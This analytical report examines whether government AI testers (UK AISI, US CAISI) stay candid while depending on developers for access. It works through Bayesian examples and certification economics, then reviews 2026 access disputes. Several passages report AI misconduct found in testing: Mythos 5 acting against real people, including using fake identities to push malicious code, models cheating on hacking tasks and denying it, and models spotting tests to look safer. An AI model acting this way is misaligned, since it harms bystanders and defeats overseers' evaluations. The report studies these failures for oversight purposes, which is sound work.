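The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2024 article drew on interviews with dozens of people who worked on AI evaluations. Many evaluators said that current methods suited companies better than regulators or the public. Large companies tended to prioritise testing for performance and for problems that might damage their reputations over testing for problems with wider social effects. A public tester that uses the companies' methods may also adopt these priorities.

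The article concluded that testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers". It argued that AISI and other regulators should be able to demand models, training data and documents, and to block unsafe releases. It predicted that a proper system would cost more than £100 million a year and suggested that an industry levy might help pay for it. A levy would be safer than a grant like OpenAI's in one respect, because a company couldn't withhold it after a bad report.

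"Only meaningful" is too strong, because developers made the repairs of 2025 even though nobody had the power to block their products. The argument is much stronger for faults that a company would rather not fix.

The institute currently gives AISI more credit and criticises its weakness more than its honesty. In July 2026 it said that AISI had built world-class technical capacity but still depended on voluntary cooperation and had no connection to regulatory action, which left a gap between finding risks and preventing them. It now wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it identifies harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

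The writer oliritchie also wants a regulator, but would keep it separate from AISI and strictly limit what the two could tell each other, so that companies could keep speaking freely to AISI. AISI already keeps companies' confidential information from the competition and communications regulators. Under this arrangement, the new regulator couldn't act on much of what AISI discovered and would have to run its own tests. Part of the gap that worries the Ada Lovelace Institute would remain.

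The same writer raises a problem that discretion can't solve. If AISI privately warns a company about a new risk and the company ignores the warning, people harmed later might sue for negligence and cite it. The company might therefore prefer never to hear about the risk. Under the participation condition, a damaging finding harms the developer only if the tester publishes it or acts on it. This legal risk would arise even if AISI told nobody else, so a tester that never published or acted on its findings could lose access too.

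### Does dependence prove capture?

Dependence gives a tester a motive to go easy on developers. Proof that this had happened would require a judgement that changed, such as a draft that lost its main finding after a company objected. No such case is publicly known at AISI or CAISI. The closest example is from 2023, when British officials backed down over access to model weights, partly to preserve good relations. But that decision was made before AISI existed, and it concerned access rather than a finding about a model.

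The lack of proof that dependence on goodwill has biased testers is only weak evidence that it hasn't, because most of the proof would be in drafts, abandoned test plans and unpublished results, which outsiders can't see.

OpenAI contributed money to the Alignment Project in February 2026, and seven months later AISI published its finding about GPT-6 Astra. The money evidently did not stop AISI from publishing that finding. This is only a rough check, because the money might still have affected findings that AISI never published, and a captured institute could still publish a few criticisms to protect its reputation.

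A better check would compare how a tester treats developers it depends on with how it treats other developers. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If they consistently described faults in Chinese models more harshly than similar faults in their partners' models, that would be evidence of bias. It would not show that dependence caused the bias, because both governments also have political reasons to be hard on Chinese developers.

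Critics also need to distinguish a captured tester from an honest one that has too little access. Suppose a model has ten serious faults. An honest tester with shallow access finds four and publishes all of them, while a captured tester with deep access finds eight and publishes four. The public learns of four faults either way, but the remedies differ. The honest tester needs more access, and stronger publication rights would not help it. The captured tester needs either the freedom to publish or some leverage over the developer. In the meantime, the captured tester may even do more good, since the developer hears about eight faults and can repair them.

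The documented problems at AISI mostly concern what it can examine and whether anyone has to act on its advice, so the evidence fits an honest tester with limited access better than one whose judgement is bent by dependence. The two can overlap, though, because a tester that wants to stay on good terms with developers may stop asking for deeper access. Its dependence then limits what it can examine, even if every report its staff write is honest.

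## What is a clean result worth if the tester never fails a model?

Customers and politicians usually see a clean result, meaning a report that finds no serious problem, or only the news that a government institute has tested a model. They don't see the tester's drafts or abandoned test plans. Either should reassure them only if a dangerous model would probably have done worse. A tester that passes every model gives the public no information about any of them, even if they are all safe.

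### A worked example

AISI and CAISI don't formally pass or fail models, but using those terms makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous. An honest tester passes 95% of the safe ones and, because its tests are imperfect, 20% of the dangerous ones.

Out of 1,000 models, 900 are safe and 100 are dangerous. The tester passes 855 of the safe models and 20 of the dangerous ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a model with a pass is dangerous:

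20 / (20 + 855) = 2.3%

The risk that a model is dangerous therefore falls by more than three-quarters if it passes and rises to 64% if it fails, since 80 of the 125 models that fail are dangerous.

Now suppose the tester suppresses 90% of its failures and reports them as passes. It runs the same tests and finds the same faults. But 72 of the 80 dangerous models that it caught now pass, and so do 40.5, on average, of the 45 safe models that it failed by mistake. The calculation becomes:

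92 / (92 + 895.5) = 9.3%

That is close to the 10% people would have assumed without any test. Few officials would report a failure as a pass, but leaving the worst result out of an otherwise positive report has much the same effect on readers.

In the terms of the participation condition, the tester's candour has fallen from 1 to 0.1. The values in between, counting only failures that the public hears about, are:

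| Tester's candour | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.4% |
| 0.25 | 8.3% |
| 0.1 | 9.3% |
| 0 | 10% |

In the original example of the participation condition, the developer would accept candour of up to 0.5. A tester that kept its access on those terms could offer the public a fall in risk from 10% to 6.4%, less than half the reduction that full candour gives.

Outsiders also have to know how candid the tester is. Suppose they think the tester is equally likely to be honest or to suppress 90% of the failures it finds. After a pass, they would still put the risk at about 6%, even if the tester is honest. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a similar problem, in which a central bank sometimes publishes its real findings and sometimes publishes whatever a political leader wants. Businesses have to decide how much to invest without knowing which they are reading.

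A long run of passes makes this worse. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 systems. With the numbers above, an honest tester would have less than a 2% chance of passing 30 models in a row, while the suppressing tester would have about a 69% chance. Someone who began with even odds that the tester was honest should lower that probability to below 3% after such a run, but raise it to about 76% if at least one of the 30 had publicly failed. One published failure therefore makes a tester much more credible, although a tester that suppresses most of its failures will occasionally publish one too.

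### Disclosure, certification and persuasion

Economists have long argued that firms will reveal their own test results without much help from a candid tester. Asseyer and Weksler, who study certification, trace this "unraveling" argument to Viscusi (1978), Grossman and Hart (1980), Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981).

Suppose five developers hold verified results that put the risk from their models at 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. If none of them publishes, customers assume the average, 6%, for all five. The developers at 2% and 4% look better if they publish, so they do. The average among the silent three is now 8%, which gives the developer at 6% a reason to publish. The average for the last two is 9%, so the developer at 8% publishes too. Only the developer at 10% stays silent, and customers can infer from its silence that its result is the worst.

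This works if customers can verify the results, if publishing costs the developer nothing, and if customers know that every developer has a result. AI testing could meet the first condition, since a tester can confirm that a developer has quoted it correctly, but it doesn't meet the last. The AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that it lacked the capacity to test every released model and aimed to publish only "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. If CAISI is under orders not to publish its findings, as reports in 2026 suggested, its silence about a model is even less informative, because it would withhold good results as well as bad ones. Customers therefore can't tell whether a developer is silent because its result was bad or for some innocent reason.

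Asseyer and Weksler find that a regulator trying to inform the market as fully as possible would choose a less precise test, because more firms would then seek certification and publish the results. This supports the case for cooperation, since the public may learn more from a fairly mild test that every developer takes than from a severe one that most refuse. But it only supports using a milder test, and doesn't justify running a severe test and hiding the results.

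A certifier can also have its own reasons for revealing little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, showed that in some markets a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum standard. Suppose products are worth anything from £0 to £100, with every value equally common, and buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless. A certifier that reveals each product's exact value earns the most by charging £50, which only the better half of sellers will pay. A certifier that reveals only that the seller paid can charge everybody almost £50, because a certified product is then worth £50 on average, so it earns about twice as much.

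AISI and CAISI charge no fees, so this motive doesn't apply to them directly. But a tester that wants as many developers as possible to take part has a similar temptation, because vague reports put off the fewest developers. Buyers of AI don't generally assume that an untested model is worthless, however, so a vague pass attracts developers less than it attracts Lizzeri's sellers.

Vague reporting may help keep a tester honest. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that producers have no incentive to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing. Similarly, a developer has little reason to pressure a tester over a report that names no developers, though the public also learns less from such a report.

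Product labels show a similar pattern. According to *Coarse Grades*, Underwriters Laboratory, which certifies the safety of consumer products, typically keeps its exact test results confidential and gives participating firms a pass/fail label. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product has met a standard for low energy use, while the EnergyGuide label, mandatory for large appliances, gives the expected energy use and cost. These are only a few examples, but one would expect voluntary schemes to be vaguer if firms can leave those that reveal more.

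A test can also be honest in every detail and still favour the company. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no evidence, the judge would acquit everyone. The prosecutor can design an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Half of the people it implicates are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing exactly how the investigation works.

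A developer could do something similar if it controlled a test. Suppose customers will buy a model only if they think it has at most a 5% chance of being dangerous. Without a test they would buy nothing, since 10% of models are dangerous. If the test passed all the safe models and 47% of the dangerous ones, just under 5% of the models that passed would be dangerous. Customers would then buy 947 of every 1,000 models. The honest tester in the first example passes only 875, but its pass is stronger evidence that a model is safe.

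Developers don't design AISI's tests, although they can influence the results by choosing which version of a model to share and when. The theory also assumes that the audience knows how the test works and that the tester must report whatever it finds, but neither is true for the public here. AISI said in 2024 that it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. That makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train its model to pass, but it also means that a customer can't tell how hard the test was.

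Frechette (2017), in a presentation of an experiment on communication, classifies these theories by whether the listener can verify the message and whether the speaker has committed in advance to a way of reporting. In disclosure theory the message is verifiable but the speaker has made no commitment, while in Bayesian persuasion the speaker is fully committed but the message is unverifiable. Economists call communication with neither verification nor commitment cheap talk. From the public's point of view, a clean result from a voluntary tester is closest to cheap talk. Cheap talk can still be informative if the speaker wants roughly what the listener wants, but critics doubt that a tester that depends on developers wants what the public wants.

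### What AISI and CAISI publish

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is clearly candid to some degree, since it often names the models it tests, even in reports that embarrass their developers. It named GPT-6 Astra in its finding about that model, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) names Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

The AI Security Institute's broader reports are less useful to someone choosing between products. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes trends across many systems, so a customer can't use it to work out which model to avoid. The institute's home page summarises a comparison of hacking ability that names two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but calls the models ahead of them only "frontier closed models". This may just be for brevity.

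CAISI gives outsiders less evidence. Its published total of more than 40 evaluations doesn't show how many models did badly. Its assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't test whether it would criticise the American developers that give it early access.

Neither institute is publicly known to have set in advance a score at which it would call a model too dangerous to release, though AISI has said it wants something close to this. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute wrote before it changed its name in February 2025, describes plans for capability thresholds, meaning specific abilities that signal a potentially severe risk and should trigger action to reduce it. AISI hoped, as a "longer-term ambition", to link each threshold to a set of tests and define beforehand which results would count as crossing it.

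The record on releases is also one-sided. Developers have publicly described changes they made after government testing, such as the repairs to ChatGPT Agent, but no developer or tester is known to have publicly reported that a finding by AISI or CAISI delayed a launch. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the intended process, in which AISI's findings help companies strengthen their safeguards. A bad result therefore usually leads to changes to the model rather than a failing verdict.

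This makes the lack of public failures much harder to interpret. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the honest tester catches 80 of them and tells the developers privately. If the developers repair all 80 before release, only 2% of the released models are dangerous. If another tester catches the same 80 but keeps quiet, and the developers release them unchanged, 10% are dangerous. No model fails publicly in either case, so the public record looks the same.

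Published accounts of repairs help outsiders tell these cases apart. OpenAI's account of the flaws in ChatGPT Agent showed that the testers could find a serious fault and that the company would act on it. This is better evidence than a clean result with no details. The evidence would be better still if the tester also published a list of the faults that developers chose not to repair.

### Does this matter if the institutes don't certify models?

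One objection is that the institutes don't pass or fail models at all. When AISI was founded, it said it had no role in designating systems as safe. In 2024 it added that it was only a "secondary check" and did not guarantee that its feedback was accurate. The AI Security Institute later wrote that the science was too young for independent tests to serve as certification. On this view, people who treat an AISI test as a pass are making a mistake that AISI warned against.

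AISI has good scientific reason to be cautious, because an official certificate would suggest more confidence than anyone should have. Low performance on one kind of hacking task, for example, is weak evidence of low performance on another. Methods also differ between countries. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that some people consider the tests an unsuitable basis for calling any model safe or unsafe, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of a common standard between AISI and CAISI.

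Even when a tester issues no certificate, the public can draw conclusions from its tests. Raconteur's *What the UK’s AI Security Institute means for buyers, not builders* says that buyers and procurement teams may at first have seen AISI's creation as "a form of reassurance", because it would tell them which models had undergone government-led safety tests, but it advises them to keep doing their own checks. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". People who hear this will reasonably assume that AISI grades models.

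AISI also encourages this reading to some extent. *Early lessons* lists public confidence among the benefits of independent testing. When the Trends Report came out, the UK government told the public that no models in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour", though it added that early signs of abilities linked to autonomy needed tracking. That statement effectively reported a clean result. The Ada Lovelace Institute had complained in 2024 that AISI's approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems were safe. If AISI claims credit for public confidence, it can't easily disclaim responsibility for what people are confident about.

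Disclaimers can reduce the problem, but only if they reach the people who rely on the test. A developer's announcement that it worked with AISI will usually reach more people than the institute's explanation of what its tests can't show. Even if nobody used the words "pass" and "fail", readers would still need to know whether the report would have looked different if the model had been dangerous.

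AISI has been willing to give bad news about AI in general. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of a parliamentary hearing, records the prime minister reading out AISI's warning that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to The Straits Times, AISI also wrote that there was no reliable proof that current safety methods would work for more powerful systems.

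Such warnings, however, are about models in general, so they give people a reason to start with a higher estimate of the risk from every new model. If that estimate rises from 10% to 20%, the risk after a pass is 5% with the honest tester and nearly 19% with the one that suppresses 90% of the failures it finds. The more seriously people take AISI's general warnings, the more they need to know whether it reports candidly on individual models.

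### How a tester can show that failure is possible

The simplest way to make a clean result meaningful is to fix thresholds in advance. For example, a tester could say that it will report a serious problem if a model completes a certain simulated attack without help, or if a skilled person can break the model's safeguards in less than a day. Officials' feelings about the developer then have less influence on how they judge the findings.

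AISI already does part of this in private. Before it receives a model, its staff write and approve the test methods, the scoring rules and a draft report, including the kinds of headline statements they expect to make. AISI calls this preregistration and does it mainly to save time and improve quality, since testers may have only a few weeks before a launch. It doesn't protect outsiders, because officials could change an unpublished plan without anyone knowing.

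Publishing the full plan would help developers prepare their models for the test. The tester could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan before the test. A hash is a short code computed from the document, and changing even one word would produce a different code. After the test, the tester could show the plan to an auditor or a parliamentary committee, who could check that it matched the published hash. This would prove that the threshold had not changed, but the tester could still have set it so high that no model would ever cross it.

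Outsiders also need to know how many tests a tester has run in total, and preferably which models it tested. Lerner and Tirole, writing about certifiers in general, call the publicity given to applications a neglected part of certification. If a certifier announces only the products that pass, outsiders cannot tell a rejected product from one that never applied.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose the tester examines half of 2,000 models, truthfully publishes all its passes, and withholds 90% of its failures. The models with no published result then include 1,000 untested models and about 112 suppressed failures, and the risk for a model in this group is about 15%. Publishing a list of every model examined would reveal most of what the tester was trying to hide, because outsiders could then pick out the suppressed failures, and the risk for each of those would be 64%.

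A useful list would also say which tests the tester ran. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has described three tiers: automated tests that take a few days, more careful tests that take one or two weeks, and intensive ones that can take several weeks. A clean result from the lightest tier deserves much less confidence than one from the most intensive. Some tests may not happen at all. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests after agents in one of its tests acted against real people, and could resume most testing only around the start of October. Without such a list, a customer might assume that AISI had checked a new model for dangerous hacking abilities during the pause and found nothing.

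Developers could reasonably object to a live list, since it could reveal an unannounced product. The tester could wait to list a model until its release, or publish the list every few months. A harder problem is that the list makes the tester's silence about a model more damaging to its developer. This has the same effect as raising the tester's candour, so by the participation condition, some developers would stop taking part unless the tester offered them something in return.

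Neither thresholds nor lists would show whether a tester is good at finding faults. To measure this, the tester could have someone deliberately give some models a dangerous ability or a broken safeguard and submit them for testing without telling its staff. The tester would then publish how many of these models its staff caught.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has used similar methods on a smaller scale. In December 2025 it published an auditing game that evaluated ten methods of detecting models that deliberately hide their abilities. In separate work on models that cheat in tests, AISI checked its automated monitor against cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. It described its results as lower bounds because the monitor might still miss some. Planted checks would apply the same idea to the whole testing process, including the staff.

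AISI's security rules would make this easier in one way, because AISI already uses code names for companies and testing exercises and limits information to those who need it. But its testers hold technical discussions with a developer's staff before and during a test, so a convincing plant would probably need the developer's help. Measuring performance well would also take many plants. If the testers caught eight out of ten, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%. After a pass from an otherwise honest tester, the remaining risk would be about 6% at the bottom of that range and less than 1% at the top.

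Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, reports that some models can detect a test and appear less dangerous during it, which weakens any clean result. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Planted checks can show that a tester would notice a dangerous model, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that the tester would tell outsiders. Staff who catch a planted fault don't have to tell a real company to delay its launch, and they don't risk losing access to its next model. Outsiders still need published thresholds and a full list of tests to judge whether the tester would report a real danger.

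## When has access been withheld, and was criticism the reason?

On four known occasions, companies have withheld something that British testers had asked for or expected. No known criticism preceded the first two. The third is harder to judge, because Anthropic held back a model four weeks after AISI published a damaging report on that model's predecessor. The fourth followed a request from the White House.

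| Date | What the testers did not get | For how long | Stated reason | Did published criticism come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Model weights | Officials dropped the request | The weights' value, and the risk that other countries would ask too | No, AISI did not yet exist |
| Spring 2024 | Early access to some developers' latest models | Unclear, at most a few months for some | Unclear to MPs, who asked ministers to find out | None known |
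| September 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | Perhaps 40 days | Only US organisations could have the model | Yes, on 4 August |
| September to October 2026 | New OpenAI and Anthropic models | 17 days between the press reports | The US government wanted to review them first | Yes, but the White House did not mention it |

No American developer is publicly known to have refused CAISI access to a model after signing an agreement with it. But CAISI has published so little about its American partners that they have had almost no criticism to retaliate against.

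### The early access that AISI expected in 2024

After the Bletchley summit, AISI expected developers to let it test their models before release. In spring 2024, Politico reported that some had not done so. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee addressed the report shortly before that year's general election, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The committee wrote that the lack of access, "if true", would undermine AISI's mission and its ability to increase public trust.

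The committee asked the government to say which models AISI had tested before release, what it had found, and whether any developer had declined to make a change. It also asked the government to name any developer that had refused access and give the developer's reasons. Computer Weekly asked the science department whether AISI had tested all the promised models, but got no response.

Criticism is a poor explanation for this episode, because AISI was about six months old and is not known to have published anything damaging about a named model by then. The episode may not have been a clear refusal either, since the companies' 2023 promise was so vague that a developer could have offered a few days with a chat window and thought it had kept its word.

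Access had improved by January 2025, while AISI was still disclosing few of its results. Supporters of cooperation could argue that AISI's discretion persuaded developers to give it more access. But AISI was also hiring good people and learning how to test models, which would have made it more useful to developers however much it published. Nothing in the record shows which explanation is correct.

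### The criticism that came before Mythos 5.1

The 2026 dispute is a better test because AISI had by then published something a developer might resent.

In July, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI agents could hack by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

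In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That leaves one such run among the other 79, about 1%, so the number of runs alone does not explain Mythos 5's higher count.

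AISI published its incident report on 4 August and named both models. It was the second unwelcome report in a fortnight. On 22 July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) had described AISI's finding that all five leading models it tested cheated on hacking tasks and that most did not admit it when asked.

The August report embarrassed AISI too. Stokel-Walker points out in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the agents did not break out of AISI's test environment. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking to measure the agents' full abilities. It had also misconfigured some of the prompts and had no real-time monitoring designed for this kind of test. So AISI could hardly have published an account that blamed only the models.

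### Was withholding Mythos 5.1 a punishment?

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, four weeks after AISI's report. The model was designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and Anthropic offered it only to approved organisations. American testers received it but AISI did not. According to Jones (*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026), this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI before releasing a model.

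One could reasonably argue from this that candour leads companies to withhold access. Anthropic, whose model had behaved worst in AISI's report, withheld its next model. OpenAI, whose model had accounted for only two of the actions, did not. Jones reports that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in the week that OpenAI released it. The order of events and the difference between the two companies are both what one would expect if Anthropic had withheld its model because of the criticism.

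Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from everyone outside the United States, not just AISI. Its launch announcement said that only "a set of US organisations" could have the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to other countries as quickly as possible. If Anthropic had wanted to punish AISI, it would have had no reason to shut out all its other foreign partners too.

Anthropic also had a recent reason to be careful about foreign access. In June the US government temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, which effectively banned foreign users from both (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). After that, Anthropic might well have waited for permission before sending a more capable hacking model abroad. Butcher (2026) makes the stronger claim, in *UK to call for AI security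 as White House reverses ban*, that a White House order prompted the restriction on Mythos 5.1.

The comparison with OpenAI is also weaker than it looks, because Jones does not say whether AISI tested Astra before or after OpenAI released it on 3 September. If AISI tested it afterwards, the model was already out, so OpenAI had not shown more goodwill than Anthropic.

Anthropic was already publishing similar criticism of itself when AISI's report appeared, which doesn't suggest that it was determined to suppress bad news about its models. On 30 July, five days before the report, it disclosed three incidents of its own in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. It disclosed a fourth on 9 September, after finding it while preparing records for METR, an independent evaluator. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company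 describes a search through about 481 million records for further cases and promises to examine the AISI incident as well.

AISI's mistakes may also explain why Anthropic did not offer it Mythos 5.1. A developer could reasonably hesitate to give a specialised hacking model to an institute that had just let an earlier one loose on the internet. AISI had also not yet lifted the pause on its highest-risk hacking tests, so it might not have been able to test Mythos 5.1 fully even with access. No one has reported that Anthropic gave AISI's mistakes as a reason. If they did play a part, AISI would have lost access because of how it ran a test, and probably would have even if it had told only Anthropic what happened.

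Retaliation is therefore possible but unlikely. US policy explains the timing almost as well as retaliation does, and it explains the breadth of the restriction much better. It is unclear whether Anthropic asked the US government to make an exception for AISI. A company annoyed with a tester might not have tried very hard to get one, and outsiders would have seen the same result either way.

The British response was mild. The Cabinet Office told reporters that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with its partners, including Anthropic. That may have been sensible diplomacy, especially if officials knew that the decision had come from Washington. But it also meant that Anthropic got little bad publicity from the British government for withholding the model, so R, the term in the participation condition for what the developer loses by refusing, stayed low.

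### The White House request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

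An American official gave Politico two reasons. The first was that the US government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the models went to partners. A few weeks' notice would be useful for this, because a model that finds software flaws quickly will find them in American government systems. The second was that OpenAI and Anthropic are "American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The official did not mention AISI's reports, or complain about its competence or its handling of secrets.

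The claim that this had always been the policy is hard to reconcile with the assurance that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, gave Parliament in July about AISI's early access. Both could be true if the US government had usually finished its review early enough to leave AISI some time before launch. In that case, AISI's access already depended on how quickly American officials worked, and the September request made this obvious.

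Politico reported that the White House had asked the companies to hold back, while Butcher writes that it had ordered them to. The difference may have mattered little to Anthropic after the June restrictions. A developer that shared a model anyway would have pleased AISI but annoyed the US government, which had far more power over it.

The request became public on 24 September, two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit to AISI. AISI could not help fix a model before launch if it got access only when the public did. The lack of access to Mythos 5.1 was worse in one respect, because AISI could not use it later as an ordinary customer.

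### How long did the interruption last?

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with their own government. Butcher says the reversal covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and followed private lobbying by Narayan. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters.

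The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, the figure Cavanaugh and Camilleri give. That is the time between Politico's report on 24 September and the Telegraph's on 11 October, so it depends on when the newspapers found out. If Butcher is right that the White House was behind the decision on Mythos 5.1, the interruption had begun by 1 September and lasted at least 40 days. The exact dates of the request and the reversal are not public.

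AISI regained access without softening its criticism. It published its critical finding about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, during the interruption, and the White House reversed its position less than two weeks later. There is no sign that the report helped, but it evidently did not prevent the reversal.

The episode fits neither side of the argument about goodwill well. AISI had spent three years building good relations with OpenAI and Anthropic, but these did not protect its access once the American government objected. A British law compelling developers to share their models might not have helped much either, because the companies would then have faced contradictory demands from two governments. If the Telegraph is right, a minister resolved the matter by talking to another government. Whether AISI's reports were harsh or mild seems to have mattered little.

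### What happened after AISI published more about Mythos 5?

On 23 October, AISI published a second, more searching report, which investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did in July. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the original test as a simulation and ran it repeatedly. They watched what the model did, read its reasoning and asked it directly what the exercise allowed.

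Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it targeted were part of the simulation, but that its grounds for this were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it would say, if asked, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers concluded that evaluators should treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when a model seems to believe it is in a simulation. Developers might otherwise use that belief to excuse any misbehaviour in a test.

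The findings are damaging to Anthropic, and AISI put the model's name in the title. AISI did find similar results in other companies' models, but the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

Anthropic published its own account on the same day and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were better at noticing a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The first explanation is much better for Anthropic's reputation, so Anthropic would presumably have removed this public disagreement if it had been able to control AISI's conclusions.

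AISI then got access to the next model in the series, Claude Mythos 5.2, and tested a version of it before release. Anthropic announced the model on 9 November, and in December AISI published an awkward finding about it too, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of cases, the pre-release version had considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test, which makes its good behaviour in tests harder to interpret.

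The date Anthropic handed over Mythos 5.2 is not public, so the handover may have come before the October report. But Anthropic had known about the August report for months and was preparing its own account of the same incident, so it can't have expected AISI to keep quiet.

This is the clearest known example of a voluntary tester criticising a developer by name and still receiving the developer's model after next. It is evidence against the strong claim that developers will cut off any tester that embarrasses them.

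This case is less evidence against the weaker claim that developers will cut off a tester whose findings seriously harm them. By late October, Mythos 5 had been in use since at least June, and Anthropic had newer models to sell. AISI's investigation did not delay a launch, and AISI did not ask Anthropic to withdraw anything. The developer's loss from a damaging finding, L in the participation condition, was therefore probably small. Anthropic may also have gained some credit by responding openly. A report in the week before a launch that the new model was too dangerous to release would have tested Anthropic's goodwill much more.

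OpenAI's record is similar but less complete. AISI still tested Astra in early September, after its July finding about cheating and its August report on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is not publicly known to have refused AISI anything on its own initiative after AISI criticised Astra on 28 September. But the White House's request was in force for the first part of that period, so one can't tell what OpenAI would have done if free to choose.

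### Why the record cannot settle the question

Four episodes are too few for statistics, even if all of them were clear. Suppose developers normally refuse 5% of requests for access and criticism raises this to 20%, which would be a serious penalty for candour. A researcher would need about 75 requests that followed criticism and 75 that did not to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual standards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is based on far fewer systems, 30-odd in all, and criticism by name has been common only since the summer of 2026.

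The list of known refusals is also probably incomplete. Journalists broke the stories about early access in 2024, Mythos 5.1 and the White House request. A tester that wants to repair its relationship with a developer has little reason to announce that the developer turned it down, and the developer has even less. A developer may also reduce access too gradually for it to count as a refusal, for example by sending the model a week later than last time or taking longer to answer questions. The government could have fixed part of this problem in 2024 by routinely naming the developers that refused, as the committee had asked.

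Self-censorship is a worse problem because it is hard to detect from the record. The developer in the earlier example accepts a tester publishing up to half of its damaging findings. If the tester guesses this and publishes only 40%, the developer never refuses it anything. An outsider would see some criticism and no retaliation, and might conclude that criticism doesn't put access at risk. But the record would look much the same if developers didn't mind criticism, so a lack of retaliation is weak evidence about whether they would punish it.

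The most useful cases are those in which the tester had little choice about being candid, and the July incident comes close. AI agents had acted against real people, at least one of whom had noticed, and AISI would have risked a scandal by concealing it. AISI therefore published a finding that it might have kept private if the same behaviour had happened inside a sealed simulation. Anthropic then withheld Mythos 5.1, probably for reasons to do with Washington, and shared Mythos 5.2. This is a single, muddled case, but it is more informative than many reports that AISI was free to soften.

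### What would confirm or refute the claim?

The strongest evidence of retaliation would be a case in which a developer withheld its next model from a tester soon after a harsh report, without any government asking it to, and kept giving models to testers that had not criticised it. The events of September 2026 met only some of these conditions. Anthropic favoured American testers over AISI, but it divided testers by nationality. Retaliation would be a much more plausible explanation if Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 to Japan's institute and left out only AISI.

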